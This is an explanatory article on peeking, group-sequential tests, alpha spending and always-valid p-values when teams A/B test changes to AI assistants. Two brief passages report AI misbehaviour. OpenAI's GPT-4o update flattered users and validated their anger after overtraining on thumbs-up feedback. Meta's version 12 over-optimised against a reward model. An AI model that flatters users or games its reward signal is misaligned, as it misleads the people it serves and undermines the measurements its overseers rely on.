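# Sequential Testing and Peeking When Many Teams Run A/B Tests on One AI Model

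## What is peeking, and why does it matter when many teams change one AI model?

An A/B test randomly assigns users to either a changed version of a product (the treatment) or the current one (the control), then compares the two groups' results. Companies that run websites rely on such tests to choose layouts and features, and companies that run AI assistants now use them to choose prompts, training data and whole models. Peeking means looking at the results while a test is still running and using them to decide whether to stop. The usual statistics assume that nobody does this, so a team that checks often enough has a good chance of finding an "improvement" in a change that does nothing, even though looking does not alter the data.

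When many teams work on one AI model, such mistakes affect other teams' tests too, because each accepted change becomes part of the model that everyone's next test starts from.

### One test, read once

Suppose users of an AI assistant give a thumbs-up in 10% of conversations. A team rewrites the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and wants to know whether users like the result better. The team tries each version on 10,000 users, with one conversation per user. The old prompt gets 1,000 thumbs-up and the new one gets 1,100.

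The null hypothesis is the claim that a test is designed to reject, here that the new prompt brings no improvement. Luck alone would typically move the gap between the groups by about 0.43 percentage points (the standard error), so a gap of one point is 2.3 standard errors wide, a ratio called the z-score. The p-value, here about 0.01, is the probability of a gap at least this wide if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions were true. It is not the probability that the new prompt brings no improvement. Patra and Jha (2026) put this confusion first in their list of warnings in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*.

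Before the test, the team picks a level, alpha, usually 5%, and it rejects the null if the p-value is at or below alpha. Rejecting a true null is a false positive, and alpha caps the probability of one. The opposite mistake is missing a real improvement. Power is the probability of detecting an improvement of a given size. With 10,000 users in each group and alpha at 5%, power is about 75% if the new prompt raises the rate from 10% to 11%, but only about 32% if it raises the rate to 10.5%. Detecting small improvements therefore takes large tests, which is one reason people grow impatient while running them.

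Alpha describes a single test. Two measures are common for a whole set of tests. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the set. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the nulls the tests reject, counted as zero when they reject none. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) suggests the family-wise rate for a change that must improve several metrics at once, and the FDR for someone who reviews many experiments to plan further work.

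Alpha and the FDR are easy to mix up. The textbook chapter *Error control* works through 200 studies, half of which test a true null, with alpha at 5% and power at 80%. The expected result is 5 false positives and 80 true ones. So 5% of the true nulls produce a false positive (alpha), while about 6% of the positive findings are false (the FDR). The FDR would be much higher if fewer of the studies tested a real effect.

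A stopping rule is whatever determines when a test ends, whether or not anyone wrote it down. In the example, the rule is "stop at 10,000 users per group". People often write down one rule and follow another. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials. In 34 of them the investigators had specified the number of patients in advance, yet in 33 they analysed results along the way, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about early stopping had no rule for it.

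### What looking early does to the error rate

Now suppose that 1,000 users per group arrive each day, and that the team checks its dashboard every evening and stops the test the first time the p-value is at or below 0.05. Suppose also that the new prompt makes no difference. The chance of a significant result on any one evening chosen beforehand is 5%. But the team keeps the test running for ten evenings unless it sees a significant result, so it has up to ten chances to get a false positive.

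Under the null, an ordinary p-value satisfies P(p_n ≤ 0.05) ≤ 0.05 if the sample size n is fixed in advance. The team acts on the smallest of its ten p-values, which has no such guarantee. With two equally spaced looks, each look rejects a true null 5% of the time, and both reject it a little under 2% of the time, so at least one rejects it in about 8% of tests. Each further look raises this rate by less than the one before, because it reuses the data from earlier looks.

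In 1969 the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe set out to calculate how fast the error grows, for binomial, normal and exponential data. They wanted to know, among other things, whether it becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests. It does not. Pocock printed the figures for normally distributed data and two-sided 5% tests, in which the null is that the two versions perform equally and a wide gap in either direction rejects it:

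| Equally spaced looks | Probability of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

Other calculations give similar results. In 1974, McPherson put the false positive rate for ten looks at nearly 20%. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits his note with bringing the problem to clinicians. Patra and Jha simulated a study with 100 looks and got 37.6%. The problem is much the same in small samples. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations in which the rate reached 14.3% with five looks, one after every ten observations.

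If the team with the dashboard looks at its results ten times, it has a 19% chance of seeing a significant difference between two equally good prompts. By symmetry, about half of these false alarms favour the new prompt, so the team would ship a useless change nearly 10% of the time, compared with 2.5% if it looked only once. It would also overstate the gain. After one day, with 1,000 users per group, a difference must be about 2.6 percentage points to be significant in a two-sided test, compared with 0.8 points after ten days. If the team stops on the first day because the new prompt is significantly ahead, it will therefore report a large improvement even when the true one is zero.

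Online dashboards let experimenters check results after every user. Johari and colleagues simulated this continuous monitoring and found that at 10,000 observations, an ordinary size for a web experiment, the false-positive rate was more than double the intended level. This was true even when experimenters took the common precaution of stopping only if a sample-size calculator, using the effect seen so far, agreed that they had enough data. That precaution amounts to requiring a z-score of about 2.8 instead of 1.96, or a p-value of about 0.005. With a stricter fixed threshold, false positives accumulate more slowly, but they still accumulate as monitoring continues.

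Repeated checking raises the false positive rate because chance swings accumulate. When there is no true difference, the z-score wanders around zero as data come in, and its largest swings grow without limit, roughly like the square root of 2 log log n. This growth is very slow, but it eventually passes any fixed threshold, which is why the last row of the table is 100%. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023), which compares methods for a commercial platform, also reports that the error rate of an ordinary z-test approaches 100% when a user keeps recomputing it. Nobody runs a test forever, so the rows for five, ten and twenty looks are the ones that matter in practice. Johari and colleagues reproduce a real dashboard on which treatment and control were identical, yet the "chance to beat baseline" still rose above 95%.

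Peeking also raises the chance of catching a real effect, and stopping early saves time and spares users the worse version. Johari and colleagues argue that experimenters should be free to stop a test when they like, and that the p-value should change to allow this.

### How a shared model changes

Teams keep changing a deployed assistant. One group proposes a new system prompt, another a different mix of training data, and a third a new reward signal (the score that training pushes the model to raise). Sometimes a whole new model is ready. Candidates that look good in offline checks go to live users in an A/B test. If a candidate wins, it becomes the version that everyone uses and the control for the next test.

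*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such programme at Meta, which develops the language models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1, the team built 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between August 2024 and April 2025. They ran an A/B test for every model update and every promising change to the training recipe, typically with 10% of traffic in each group and a readout after one week. They judged the results by engagement breadth, roughly how regularly people used the product, and engagement depth, how much they used it if they used it at all.

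Seven of the eight versions after launch beat the version before them. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Version 11, for instance, raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%. With version 12, breadth rose by a negligible 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute the poor result to over-optimisation. Version 12 had been trained to score well on a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. The reward model rated version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. Afterwards, the team treated any figure above 65% as a warning.

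Luck is a poor explanation for a run like this. Most of the gains were statistically significant, several were large, and ordinary statistics work for a test that lasts a fixed week and is read once. But besides the eight releases, Nie and colleagues also tested individual ingredients, such as fresher training prompts (10.6% more depth than older ones), a different reinforcement learning method (1.52% more breadth) and image generation (1.7% more breadth). They also trained each new version on conversations from the previous release, so a wrongly accepted change could affect the training data as well as the baseline.

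CharacterFlywheel was one programme with a common plan, so a second Meta paper gives a better idea of the competition for users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) studied 27 experiments on a deployed assistant, with 489 comparisons between a candidate and its control. The candidates ranged from model checkpoints (snapshots of a model in training) to reworded system prompts. Each readout took seven days, test slots were scarce, and teams had more candidates than a typical experiment could resolve. Tests can share the same users only if the changes do not affect each other, which is hard to arrange when every change ends up in one model's behaviour. These readouts, like CharacterFlywheel's, had a fixed length. Peeking becomes a danger where teams choose their own end dates, and scarce slots give them a reason to end early.

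Even a perfectly run test of the thumbs-up rate measures only how often users click thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to click it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often skip it when the assistant asks a useful clarifying question. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to the news report *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had thought the model slightly off, but the company launched it because the A/B results were good. OpenAI attributed the flattery to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Better stopping rules would not have helped, because the problem was what the company measured.

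### Many looks, many tests, many deciders

Three different problems hide behind the worry that a company "tests too much", and solving one of them leaves the others in place.

Peeking, in the strict sense, means looking at the results of one test many times while it runs. For example, the prompt team might check its results ten times and stop when they look best. Each look reuses data from earlier looks, and the false positive rate grows with the number of looks, as in Pocock's table. The known fixes are tests with planned interim looks and always-valid p-values, which limit the false positive rate no matter when the team stops the test.

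Running many tests produces false positives even if nobody peeks. If twenty teams each test a useless change, once and correctly at the 5% level, they will get one false positive on average. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) also distinguishes this problem, called multiple testing, from peeking. Peeking concerns successive, dependent results within one test, whereas multiple testing concerns decisions across different tests, which may or may not depend on each other.

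When many teams test changes to one model, someone may also stop a test because of results from other tests. The prompt team might end its test on Thursday because the data team's change has just won and is about to replace the control. Or a manager with six running tests might stop the one that looks best before a launch. Whether a guarantee that holds for one team watching its own data also covers such a stop depends on what information the proof allows a stopping rule to use.

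## How do group-sequential tests allow planned early looks?

A group-sequential test lets a team look at interim results several times and stop at any look. Each look has its own threshold, set high enough that the chance of a false positive across all the looks is alpha. Statisticians developed these designs for clinical trials in the 1970s, and technology companies have since adapted them for A/B tests.

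### Dividing alpha among the looks

The simplest plan splits alpha equally among the looks. With five looks and a two-sided alpha of 5%, the team tests at 1% each time, so it needs a z-score of 2.58 instead of the usual 1.96. The overall chance of a false positive cannot exceed 5%, because it is never more than the sum of the chances at each look. But the plan is stricter than it needs to be, because the looks share data, and a test that gives a false positive at one look often gives one at other looks too. According to the University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2023), from a course on clinical trials, the overall false positive rate for five equally spaced looks at 1% is 3.3%.

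Group-sequential designs set their thresholds by accounting for the overlap in data between looks. If a team looks after a fraction s of the planned data and again after a larger fraction t, the two z-scores have a correlation of √(s/t). For five equally spaced looks, the correlation is 0.71 between the first and second and 0.89 between the fourth and fifth. From these correlations, a computer can calculate the probability of crossing at least one threshold when the null is true, and the designer adjusts the thresholds until that probability is exactly 5%.

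Many sets of thresholds meet that condition. In 1977 Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look, which for five looks is a z-score of 2.41 (a p-value of about 0.016). Two years later O'Brien and Fleming proposed thresholds that start very high and fall, which for five looks are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, write these thresholds as 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k.

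This example uses the prompt test from the previous section, with 10,000 users per group over ten days, and assumes the team looks at the results every second evening. The daily figures are invented, but they end at the same totals of 1,000 and 1,100 thumbs-up.

| Day | Users per group | Thumbs-up, old prompt | Thumbs-up, new prompt | z-score | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
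| 2 | 2,000 | 200 | 230 | 1.53 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 400 | 458 | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 600 | 670 | 2.08 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 800 | 880 | 2.06 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

A team that peeked with the ordinary threshold of 1.96 would declare the new prompt the winner on day 4. Under Pocock's plan, the z-score never reaches the threshold of 2.41, so the test ends without a winner. Under O'Brien and Fleming's plan, the new prompt wins on day 10.

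The thresholds can be expressed as the lead in thumbs-up needed to stop the test. O'Brien and Fleming's plan requires a lead of about 90 at every look, regardless of the number of users so far. Pocock's plan requires about 47 on day 2 and about 105 on day 10, so it stops sooner when the effect is large. If 12.5% of users had given the new prompt a thumbs-up throughout, the z-score would have been 2.50 on day 2, enough to stop under Pocock's plan, and 3.54 on day 4, enough to stop under O'Brien and Fleming's.

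The team has to pick one plan before the test starts. If it chooses a plan after seeing which threshold the data cross, or if two people apply different plans to the same data and either can launch, the total error can exceed 5%.

Early looks also reduce power somewhat, by an amount that depends mostly on the final threshold. In an example from the University of Washington lecture, a trial with one look needs 165 patients per group for 90% power. With four looks, it needs 168 with O'Brien-Fleming-type thresholds and 195 with Pocock-type thresholds. According to the lecture, Pocock recommends against his own procedure.

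### Spending alpha without a fixed timetable

Both plans assume that the team knows the number of looks in advance and spaces them equally. These assumptions were awkward for the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. Its monitoring board planned seven analyses with O'Brien-Fleming thresholds. At the sixth, the test statistic was 2.82 against a threshold of 2.23, and the board stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics then pointed out that the board had met on calendar dates, whereas the thresholds assumed equal numbers of deaths between meetings. It was also unclear what the board should have done if it had wanted an extra meeting.

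Lan and DeMets responded in 1983 with the alpha spending function. Instead of fixing thresholds, the designer fixes how much of alpha the test may have used by the time a given fraction t of the planned data has arrived. The function starts at zero and reaches alpha when t is 1. Two versions are standard. For a two-sided 5% test, which allows 2.5% in each direction, the amount spent per direction is:

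- O'Brien-Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(2.24/√t), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x
- Pocock type: 0.025 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

The table sums both directions. Its O'Brien-Fleming-type thresholds come from the manual *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996) and are close to the original O'Brien-Fleming thresholds.

| Share of planned data | Alpha spent, Pocock type | Alpha spent, O'Brien-Fleming type | Threshold, O'Brien-Fleming type |
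|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.48% | 0.0001% | 4.88 |
| 40% | 2.62% | 0.08% | 3.36 |
| 60% | 3.54% | 0.76% | 2.68 |
| 80% | 4.32% | 2.44% | 2.29 |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 2.03 |

At the first look, the team sets the threshold so that, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability of crossing it equals the alpha spent so far. At each later look, it sets the threshold so that the probability of having crossed at any look up to then equals the new total. The team can calculate each threshold without knowing when the next look will be. Suppose the prompt team looks after 2,900 users per group, after 5,500, and at the end. With O'Brien-Fleming-type spending, its thresholds are 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97. If it skips a look, the unspent alpha remains available for later ones.

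The team no longer has to fix the number and timing of looks in advance, but it still has to choose the spending function beforehand. It also needs a planned maximum sample size to calculate what fraction of the data has arrived. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* reports simulations in which that maximum was wrong, using one-sided 5% tests with 14 to 56 looks. When tests ran well past the planned size, the false-positive rate was 7% to 8%, even though the simulation adjusted the thresholds for the overrun. When tests stopped well short of it, the rate was 1% to 3%, and the tests lost power. Spotify uses alpha spending anyway, because its data arrive in daily batches and the method had more power than always-valid tests when the planned maximum was right.

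Look times must also not depend on the results. Thursday's threshold is valid only if the team would have looked on Thursday whatever it saw on Wednesday. If the team adds the look because Wednesday's z-score fell just short, it gives extra chances to the tests closest to a false positive. However, DeMets and Lan report that with the two standard spending functions, the overall error rate hardly changes even if monitors more than double the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend. They also cite a worst-case analysis in which deliberate abuse could double alpha, though not with the functions in common use. Continuing to test after all the alpha has been spent is a more serious mistake.

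### A plan for A/B tests at Meta

Product teams have been slow to adopt these designs, partly because the classical ones raise the final threshold, so a change could pass the company's ordinary test and still fail the sequential one. In *Let Them Peek* (October 2026), Perini, Garrard and colleagues developed a design for Meta that keeps the final threshold unchanged.

Under this plan, the team calculates the predictive probability of success every day. This is the probability, given the data so far, that the change will pass the ordinary test on the last day. The team launches the change if this probability rises above an upper limit X, abandons it if the probability falls below a lower limit Y (called stopping for futility), and otherwise continues the test. On the last day the probability is either 0 or 1, so the decision is the same as in the ordinary test.

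These limits determine boundaries for the estimated improvement. Let c be the threshold on the last day, SE(t) the standard error today and SE(T) the standard error on the last day. If the team assumes nothing beforehand about the size of the effect, as Perini and colleagues did, the estimate on the last day will probably be near today's, give or take √(SE(t)² − SE(T)²). The upper boundary is c plus a multiple of that quantity, and the lower boundary is c minus another multiple, where X and Y set the multiples. The boundaries narrow over time and meet at c on the last day.

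Someone who visits on Monday often visits on Tuesday too and behaves similarly, so the second day adds less information than a day of new users would. Teams that ignore this will underestimate the standard error and launch too many useless changes. Perini and colleagues measured the correlations between days in A/A tests, in which both groups receive the same version. They then replaced the number of days, t, with an effective number, t² divided by the sum of all entries in the t-by-t matrix of those correlations. If every pair of days had a correlation of 0.1, 14 days would count as about six independent days.

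The researchers wanted a false-positive rate of at most 10% and at least 80% power for the smallest effect of interest. They allowed daily looks from day 5 and used about 100,000 simulated experiments to find the values of X, Y and the last day that gave the shortest average test. The best plan had a last day of 17 and lasted 8.16 days on average, compared with 9.01 days for O'Brien-Fleming, which also had a last day of 17, and 9.41 days for Pocock, which had a last day of 21. With a last day of 14, the length of the standard test, the new plan averaged 9.17 days, so some of the saving comes from letting a few undecided tests run longer.

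They then applied the plan, without further tuning, to about 2,000 real A/A and A/B experiments. The experiments reached a decision after 7.97 days on average instead of 14, a 43% reduction. If teams freed their slots as soon as a decision was reached, Meta could run 76% more experiments. The estimated false-positive rate and power were statistically consistent with their targets of 10% and 80%.

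The false-positive figure is the more reliable of the two, because every launch in an A/A test is a mistake. Nobody knows the true effects in the A/B tests, so Perini and colleagues assumed that the 14-day test had 80% power and checked whether the new plan detected as many improvements. The result supports the claim that stopping early loses little power compared with the 14-day test, whatever that test's power is. The 10% target is also lenient. A change with no effect wins only 2.5% of the time in the prompt team's two-sided 5% test, and a plan that strict would need longer tests.

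Perini and colleagues argue that always-valid methods are too conservative for teams with a deadline, but they left a comparison with those methods for a later version of the paper. They postponed it because the result would depend heavily on how they tuned the always-valid method to a fixed horizon.

### When the owner does not obey the plan

All these error rates are calculated on the assumption that the test stops when the plan requires it. Perini and colleagues observe that experiment owners often keep the test running to confirm an early result with more data or to give other metrics time to stabilize. Whether the delay matters depends on which boundary the data have crossed.

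If owners keep running tests that have crossed the futility boundary, Meta's plan will let through more than 10% of useless changes. The last look uses the ordinary threshold, which on its own would let through 10%. Early launches add useless changes that happened to be ahead on, say, day 6 but would have fallen back by day 17. The total stays within 10% only because stopping for futility removes some useless changes that would otherwise have recovered and won.

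A futility boundary of this kind is called binding, because the error guarantee depends on people obeying it. With a non-binding boundary, the designer sets the upper thresholds as if nobody will ever stop for futility. This makes them slightly higher, but an owner can then overrule the boundary without exceeding alpha. *Spending functions*, a chapter of the manual for the statistical package gsDesign, gives a four-look example with a one-sided alpha of 2.5%. The false-positive probability is 2.43% if the trial always continues past the futility boundary and 2.27% if it always stops there. The non-binding version is safer where owners are free to continue a losing test.

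Delaying a launch does not raise the false-positive rate. Once the z-score crosses the upper boundary, the test has rejected the null, and later data cannot increase the probability of having rejected it. DeMets and Lan point out that if the owner waits and then demands further evidence, fewer results qualify for a launch and the false-positive rate falls. However, the delay uses up the time that the plan was meant to save. Owners can also abandon a test early for another reason, such as harm to a second metric, as long as they do not claim a significant improvement.

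Perini and colleagues propose that an automated agent should end a test when it reaches the stopping boundary and explain the decision to the owner. The agent could delay stopping only if the data failed a quality check that the team had specified in advance. The proposal is a sketch, and they have not reported a trial of it.

### Shorter on average, longer at worst

Most changes that companies test do not help, so stopping failures early may save more traffic than stopping successes early. Ho and Thomas (2026), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test Using Z-Statistics (SPRT-Z)*, built a test around this idea for the software company Atlassian. It is based on Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, which compares how well the data fit the claim that the change has no effect against how well they fit the claim that it has the smallest effect worth launching.

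In the one-sided version, the score is zψ − ψ²/2, where z is the current z-score and ψ is the z-score the team would expect by now if the change had exactly that smallest effect. With alpha at 5% and a target power of 80%, the team launches the change if the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05), about 2.77, and abandons it if the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95), about −1.56. Each user enters the analysis only once, after a fixed observation period such as seven days, which avoids the problem of correlated days. The team uses a simulation to set the maximum sample size.

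Ho and Thomas compared this test with a group-sequential one that also had a futility boundary, after tuning both to about 5% false positives and 80% power. The figures are total users across both groups:

| | SPRT-z | Group-sequential | Fixed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average if the change has no effect | 5,826 | 6,613 | 9,140 |
| Average at the smallest effect worth launching | 6,400 | 7,304 | 9,140 |
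| Maximum | 16,644 | 11,400 | 9,140 |

SPRT-z needed about 12% fewer users on average than the group-sequential test, but its maximum was nearly 50% larger. When both tests had the same maximum of 15,660 users, the group-sequential test had 91% power and SPRT-z had 80%, although the group-sequential test used more users when the change had no effect. The comparison covers only one kind of simulated data, but it suggests that SPRT-z suits a platform that is short of test slots, while a team with a firm launch date may do better with the group-sequential plan.

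SPRT-z also controls false positives less reliably under some conditions. Ho and Thomas simulated treatments that left the average unchanged but altered the shape of the distribution, for example by making a few users extremely active. SPRT-z had a false-positive rate between 6.1% and 7.6% in three of these nine scenarios. The group-sequential test was also affected, but less, with a rate of about 6%. Stricter settings brought SPRT-z's rate below 4% in all nine scenarios but reduced its power, to 68% and 59% in the two hardest.

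At Atlassian, 38 of the 46 experiments that used a group-sequential test stopped at the futility boundary, and the other eight stopped at the upper boundary. The median experiment needed 45.5% fewer users than its fixed-sample plan. Ten needed more users than planned, up to 3.4 times as many. We can't tell how many of the eight winners were false positives, because the true effects are unknown.

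## How does an always-valid p-value survive any stopping rule?

A team can check an always-valid p-value as often as it likes. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that this p-value ever falls to alpha or below is at most alpha, however long the test runs. The team needs no timetable, spending function or maximum sample size. But it needs stronger evidence to declare a winner than it would with a group-sequential test.

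The method is easiest to understand as gambling. Someone bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds, and the more money she makes, the stronger the evidence against it.

### A fair bet against the null

Suppose users of the AI assistant arrive in pairs, one with the old prompt and one with the new. The gambler ignores all but the deciding pairs, in which exactly one user gives a thumbs-up. If the two prompts are equally good, that user is as likely to have the old prompt as the new one, so each deciding pair is like the toss of a fair coin.

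The gambler starts with $1 and bets 20% of her money on the new prompt in each pair. Her money is multiplied by 1.2 if the new prompt wins and by 0.8 if it loses. Under the null, the expected factor is ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. Statisticians call such a factor an e-value, meaning a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null. A large e-value is evidence against the null because a fair bet rarely pays that much.

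She reinvests everything, so her wealth is the product of all the factors so far. If the new prompt wins 60 of the first 100 deciding pairs, she has 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about $7.50. This number is also a likelihood ratio, meaning the results are 7.5 times as probable if the new prompt wins 60% of deciding pairs as if it wins half. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains that the likelihood ratio is the best bet for someone who knows the true winning rate, because it makes the logarithm of wealth grow fastest on average.

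Her wealth is a test martingale, a process that starts at 1, never goes negative, and has an expected next value equal to its current value, given everything that has happened so far.

The formal name for "everything that has happened so far" is the filtration, the record of what the experimenter knows at each moment. In the simplest case, it contains only the results of the test's own users. A stopping time is a stopping rule that someone can follow using only this record. "Stop after 1,000 pairs" and "stop when wealth reaches $20" are stopping times. "Stop when wealth is at its highest" is not, because nobody can know that wealth has peaked until later. The guarantee holds only if the bets are fair given everything in the record.

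### Ville's inequality

In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. In general, the probability that a test martingale ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as she has 1/α, or at some deadline if she never gets there.
2. Every bet is fair, and so is not betting, so her expected wealth at the deadline is still 1.
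3. Let q be the probability that she reached 1/α. In those cases she has at least 1/α, and in all others she has at least zero, so her expected wealth is at least q/α. Since her expected wealth is 1, q is at most α. (This step is Markov's inequality.)
4. The same limit holds for every deadline, however distant, so it also holds without one.

The proof uses one particular stopping rule, but the result holds for any rule. A team can stop with $20 or more only if the wealth reached $20 at some point, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

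The true chance is usually slightly lower, because wealth moves in jumps. A gambler with $19 who wins the next pair has $22.80, more than she needed. Ramdas and colleagues consider the difference minor in practice.

The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the gambler's highest wealth so far. If her wealth rises to $8 and then falls to $3, the p-value stays at 1/8, or 0.125. It reaches 0.05 when her wealth first reaches $20. Johari and colleagues call a p-value always valid if, under the null, P(p_T ≤ s) ≤ s for every stopping time T and every s between 0 and 1. They show that any family of sequential tests, one for each alpha, produces such a p-value, as long as a test with a larger alpha never rejects later than one with a smaller alpha. The p-value is the smallest alpha whose test would have rejected by now.

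The highest wealth reached so far is not an e-value, because its expected value under the null can exceed 1. Anyone combining evidence from several tests should therefore use current wealth.

Most null hypotheses cover many possibilities. "The new prompt brings no improvement" is true if the new prompt is equally good, slightly worse or much worse. The bet on deciding pairs handles all three, since it is fair if the prompts are equally good and loses money on average if the new one is worse. For more complicated nulls, statisticians imagine a separate gambler betting against each possibility and report the wealth of the poorest one. This wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose value at any stopping time is an e-value. Ville's inequality holds for e-processes too. According to Ramdas and colleagues, e-processes exist for some nulls against which no single gambler has a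 useful fair bet.

Most of these ideas are old. Wald's sequential probability ratio test used likelihood ratios, but it required a stopping rule fixed in advance. Around 1970 Robbins, working with Darling and Siegmund, developed tests that an experimenter could continue indefinitely. Ramdas and colleagues write that this work was a small niche until about 2017. Johari and colleagues had applied it to A/B testing before then, and Optimizely, a commercial platform, launched their method in January 2015.

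### The mixture test

If the thumbs-up rates are really 10% and 11%, the new prompt wins only about 53% of deciding pairs. The gambler who stakes 20% has picked the better prompt, but her stake is too large for such a small advantage, and she will typically have about one cent left after 500 deciding pairs. A gambler who stakes 5% would reach $20 after roughly 2,100 deciding pairs. The right stake depends on the size of the effect, which nobody knows beforehand.

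The solution is to divide the first dollar among many gamblers, have each bet on a different effect size, and add up their wealth. The total is still a test martingale, because an average of fair bets is fair even when all the bets depend on the same data. The shares must be fixed before the data arrive. Gamblers who bet on the wrong size lose their shares, but those close to the truth eventually make up for those losses.

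Johari and colleagues use a version called the mixture sequential probability ratio test, which Robbins introduced in 1970. Let d be the observed difference between the groups, and let V be its estimated variance (the square of the standard error). In a large test, d is approximately normal, with variance V and a mean equal to the true effect. A gambler who bets on an effect of θ then has wealth

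exp(θd/V − θ²/(2V)).

Now divide the dollar among values of θ according to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². If true effects varied in this way, d would be normal with variance V + τ², the sum of the variation in effects and the noise. Under the null, its variance is just V. The combined wealth, written Λ, is the ratio of these two normal densities at d:

Λ = √(V/(V + τ²)) × exp(τ²d² / (2V(V + τ²)))

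The first factor lowers Λ because the test spreads its weight over many possible effect sizes, and the second grows with the size of the observed difference. The team rejects the null when Λ reaches 1/α. The test is two-sided because half of the weight is on negative effects. *Calculating Always-Valid p-values in R* (Stevenson, 2019) implements the equations in code.

In Bayesian terms, Λ is a Bayes factor with the normal distribution of effects as its prior. The false-positive guarantee does not depend on whether anyone believes this prior, which here only describes how the gamblers divide their money.

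### A worked example

Suppose the prompt team runs a larger test, with 50,000 users per group. A thumbs-up rate of about 10% gives each user's outcome a variance of 0.09. The new prompt is ahead by 0.45 percentage points (d = 0.0045), and the team has chosen τ = 0.005, or half a percentage point.

V is 2 × 0.09/50,000 = 0.0000036, so the standard error is 0.19 points and the z-score is 2.37. An ordinary two-sided test, read once, gives a p-value of 0.018. In the mixture test, the first factor is 0.355 and the second is 11.7, so Λ is about 4.1 and 1/Λ is about 0.24. The always-valid p-value is about 0.24, unless Λ was higher earlier in the test.

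The difference is large because the ordinary p-value covers only one planned reading, while 0.24 is an upper limit on the chance, under the null, that Λ would ever reach 4.1, even if the test never ended. Even a gambler who had bet on an effect of exactly 0.45 points from the start would have $16.65, still short of $20.

Solving Λ = 20 for the z-score gives the threshold at each sample size. For τ = 0.005 and alpha at 5%, the thresholds are:

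| Users per group | z-score needed to reject |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.08 |
| 5,000 | 3.99 |
| 10,000 | 3.44 |
| 50,000 | 3.04 |
| 100,000 | 3.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.32 |

The threshold is lowest at about 60,000 users per group and then rises slowly, roughly like √(log n). Chance swings in the z-score eventually exceed any fixed threshold, but they grow more slowly than this one, so a test can run forever without rejecting a true null.

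If the lead stayed at 0.45 points, an ordinary test would become significant at about 34,000 users per group and the mixture test at about 82,000.

The team could also use the mixture test in the ten-day example from the previous section. With τ set to one percentage point, the results are:

| Day | z-score | Ordinary p-value | Λ | Always-valid p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.53 | 0.126 | 1.27 | 0.786 |
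| 4 | 2.10 | 0.036 | 2.51 | 0.398 |
| 6 | 2.08 | 0.038 | 2.52 | 0.396 |
| 8 | 2.06 | 0.039 | 2.44 | 0.396 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 0.021 | 3.73 | 0.268 |

On day 8, Λ falls but the p-value stays the same. The new prompt won on day 10 under O'Brien and Fleming's plan, but the mixture test is still far from a decision that day. The team can continue on day 11, though, which it could not do under a plan that had spent all its alpha. With a larger effect, the two methods stop closer together. If 12.5% of users had given the new prompt a thumbs-up throughout, Λ would have passed 20 on day 4, the same day that O'Brien and Fleming's plan would have stopped.

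The team must choose τ before it sees any data. A poor choice slows the test but does not raise the false-positive rate. Johari and colleagues recommend matching τ roughly to the typical size of true effects on the platform. In their simulations, a τ that was wrong by a factor of 10 lengthened the average test by less than 5%, and one that was wrong by a factor of 1,000 doubled it. Those averages cover effects of many sizes, and a single test can slow down more. In the example with 50,000 users per group, raising τ from half a point to five points would raise the threshold from 3.04 to 3.54. With the same observed difference, the test would need about 36% more data to reach the higher threshold.

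The same calculation gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each moment of the test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true effect. To build one, the team runs the mixture test against every possible effect size, not only zero, and keeps the sizes it has not rejected. At 50,000 users per group, the interval runs from −0.13 to 1.03 points, compared with 0.08 to 0.82 for the ordinary 95% interval.

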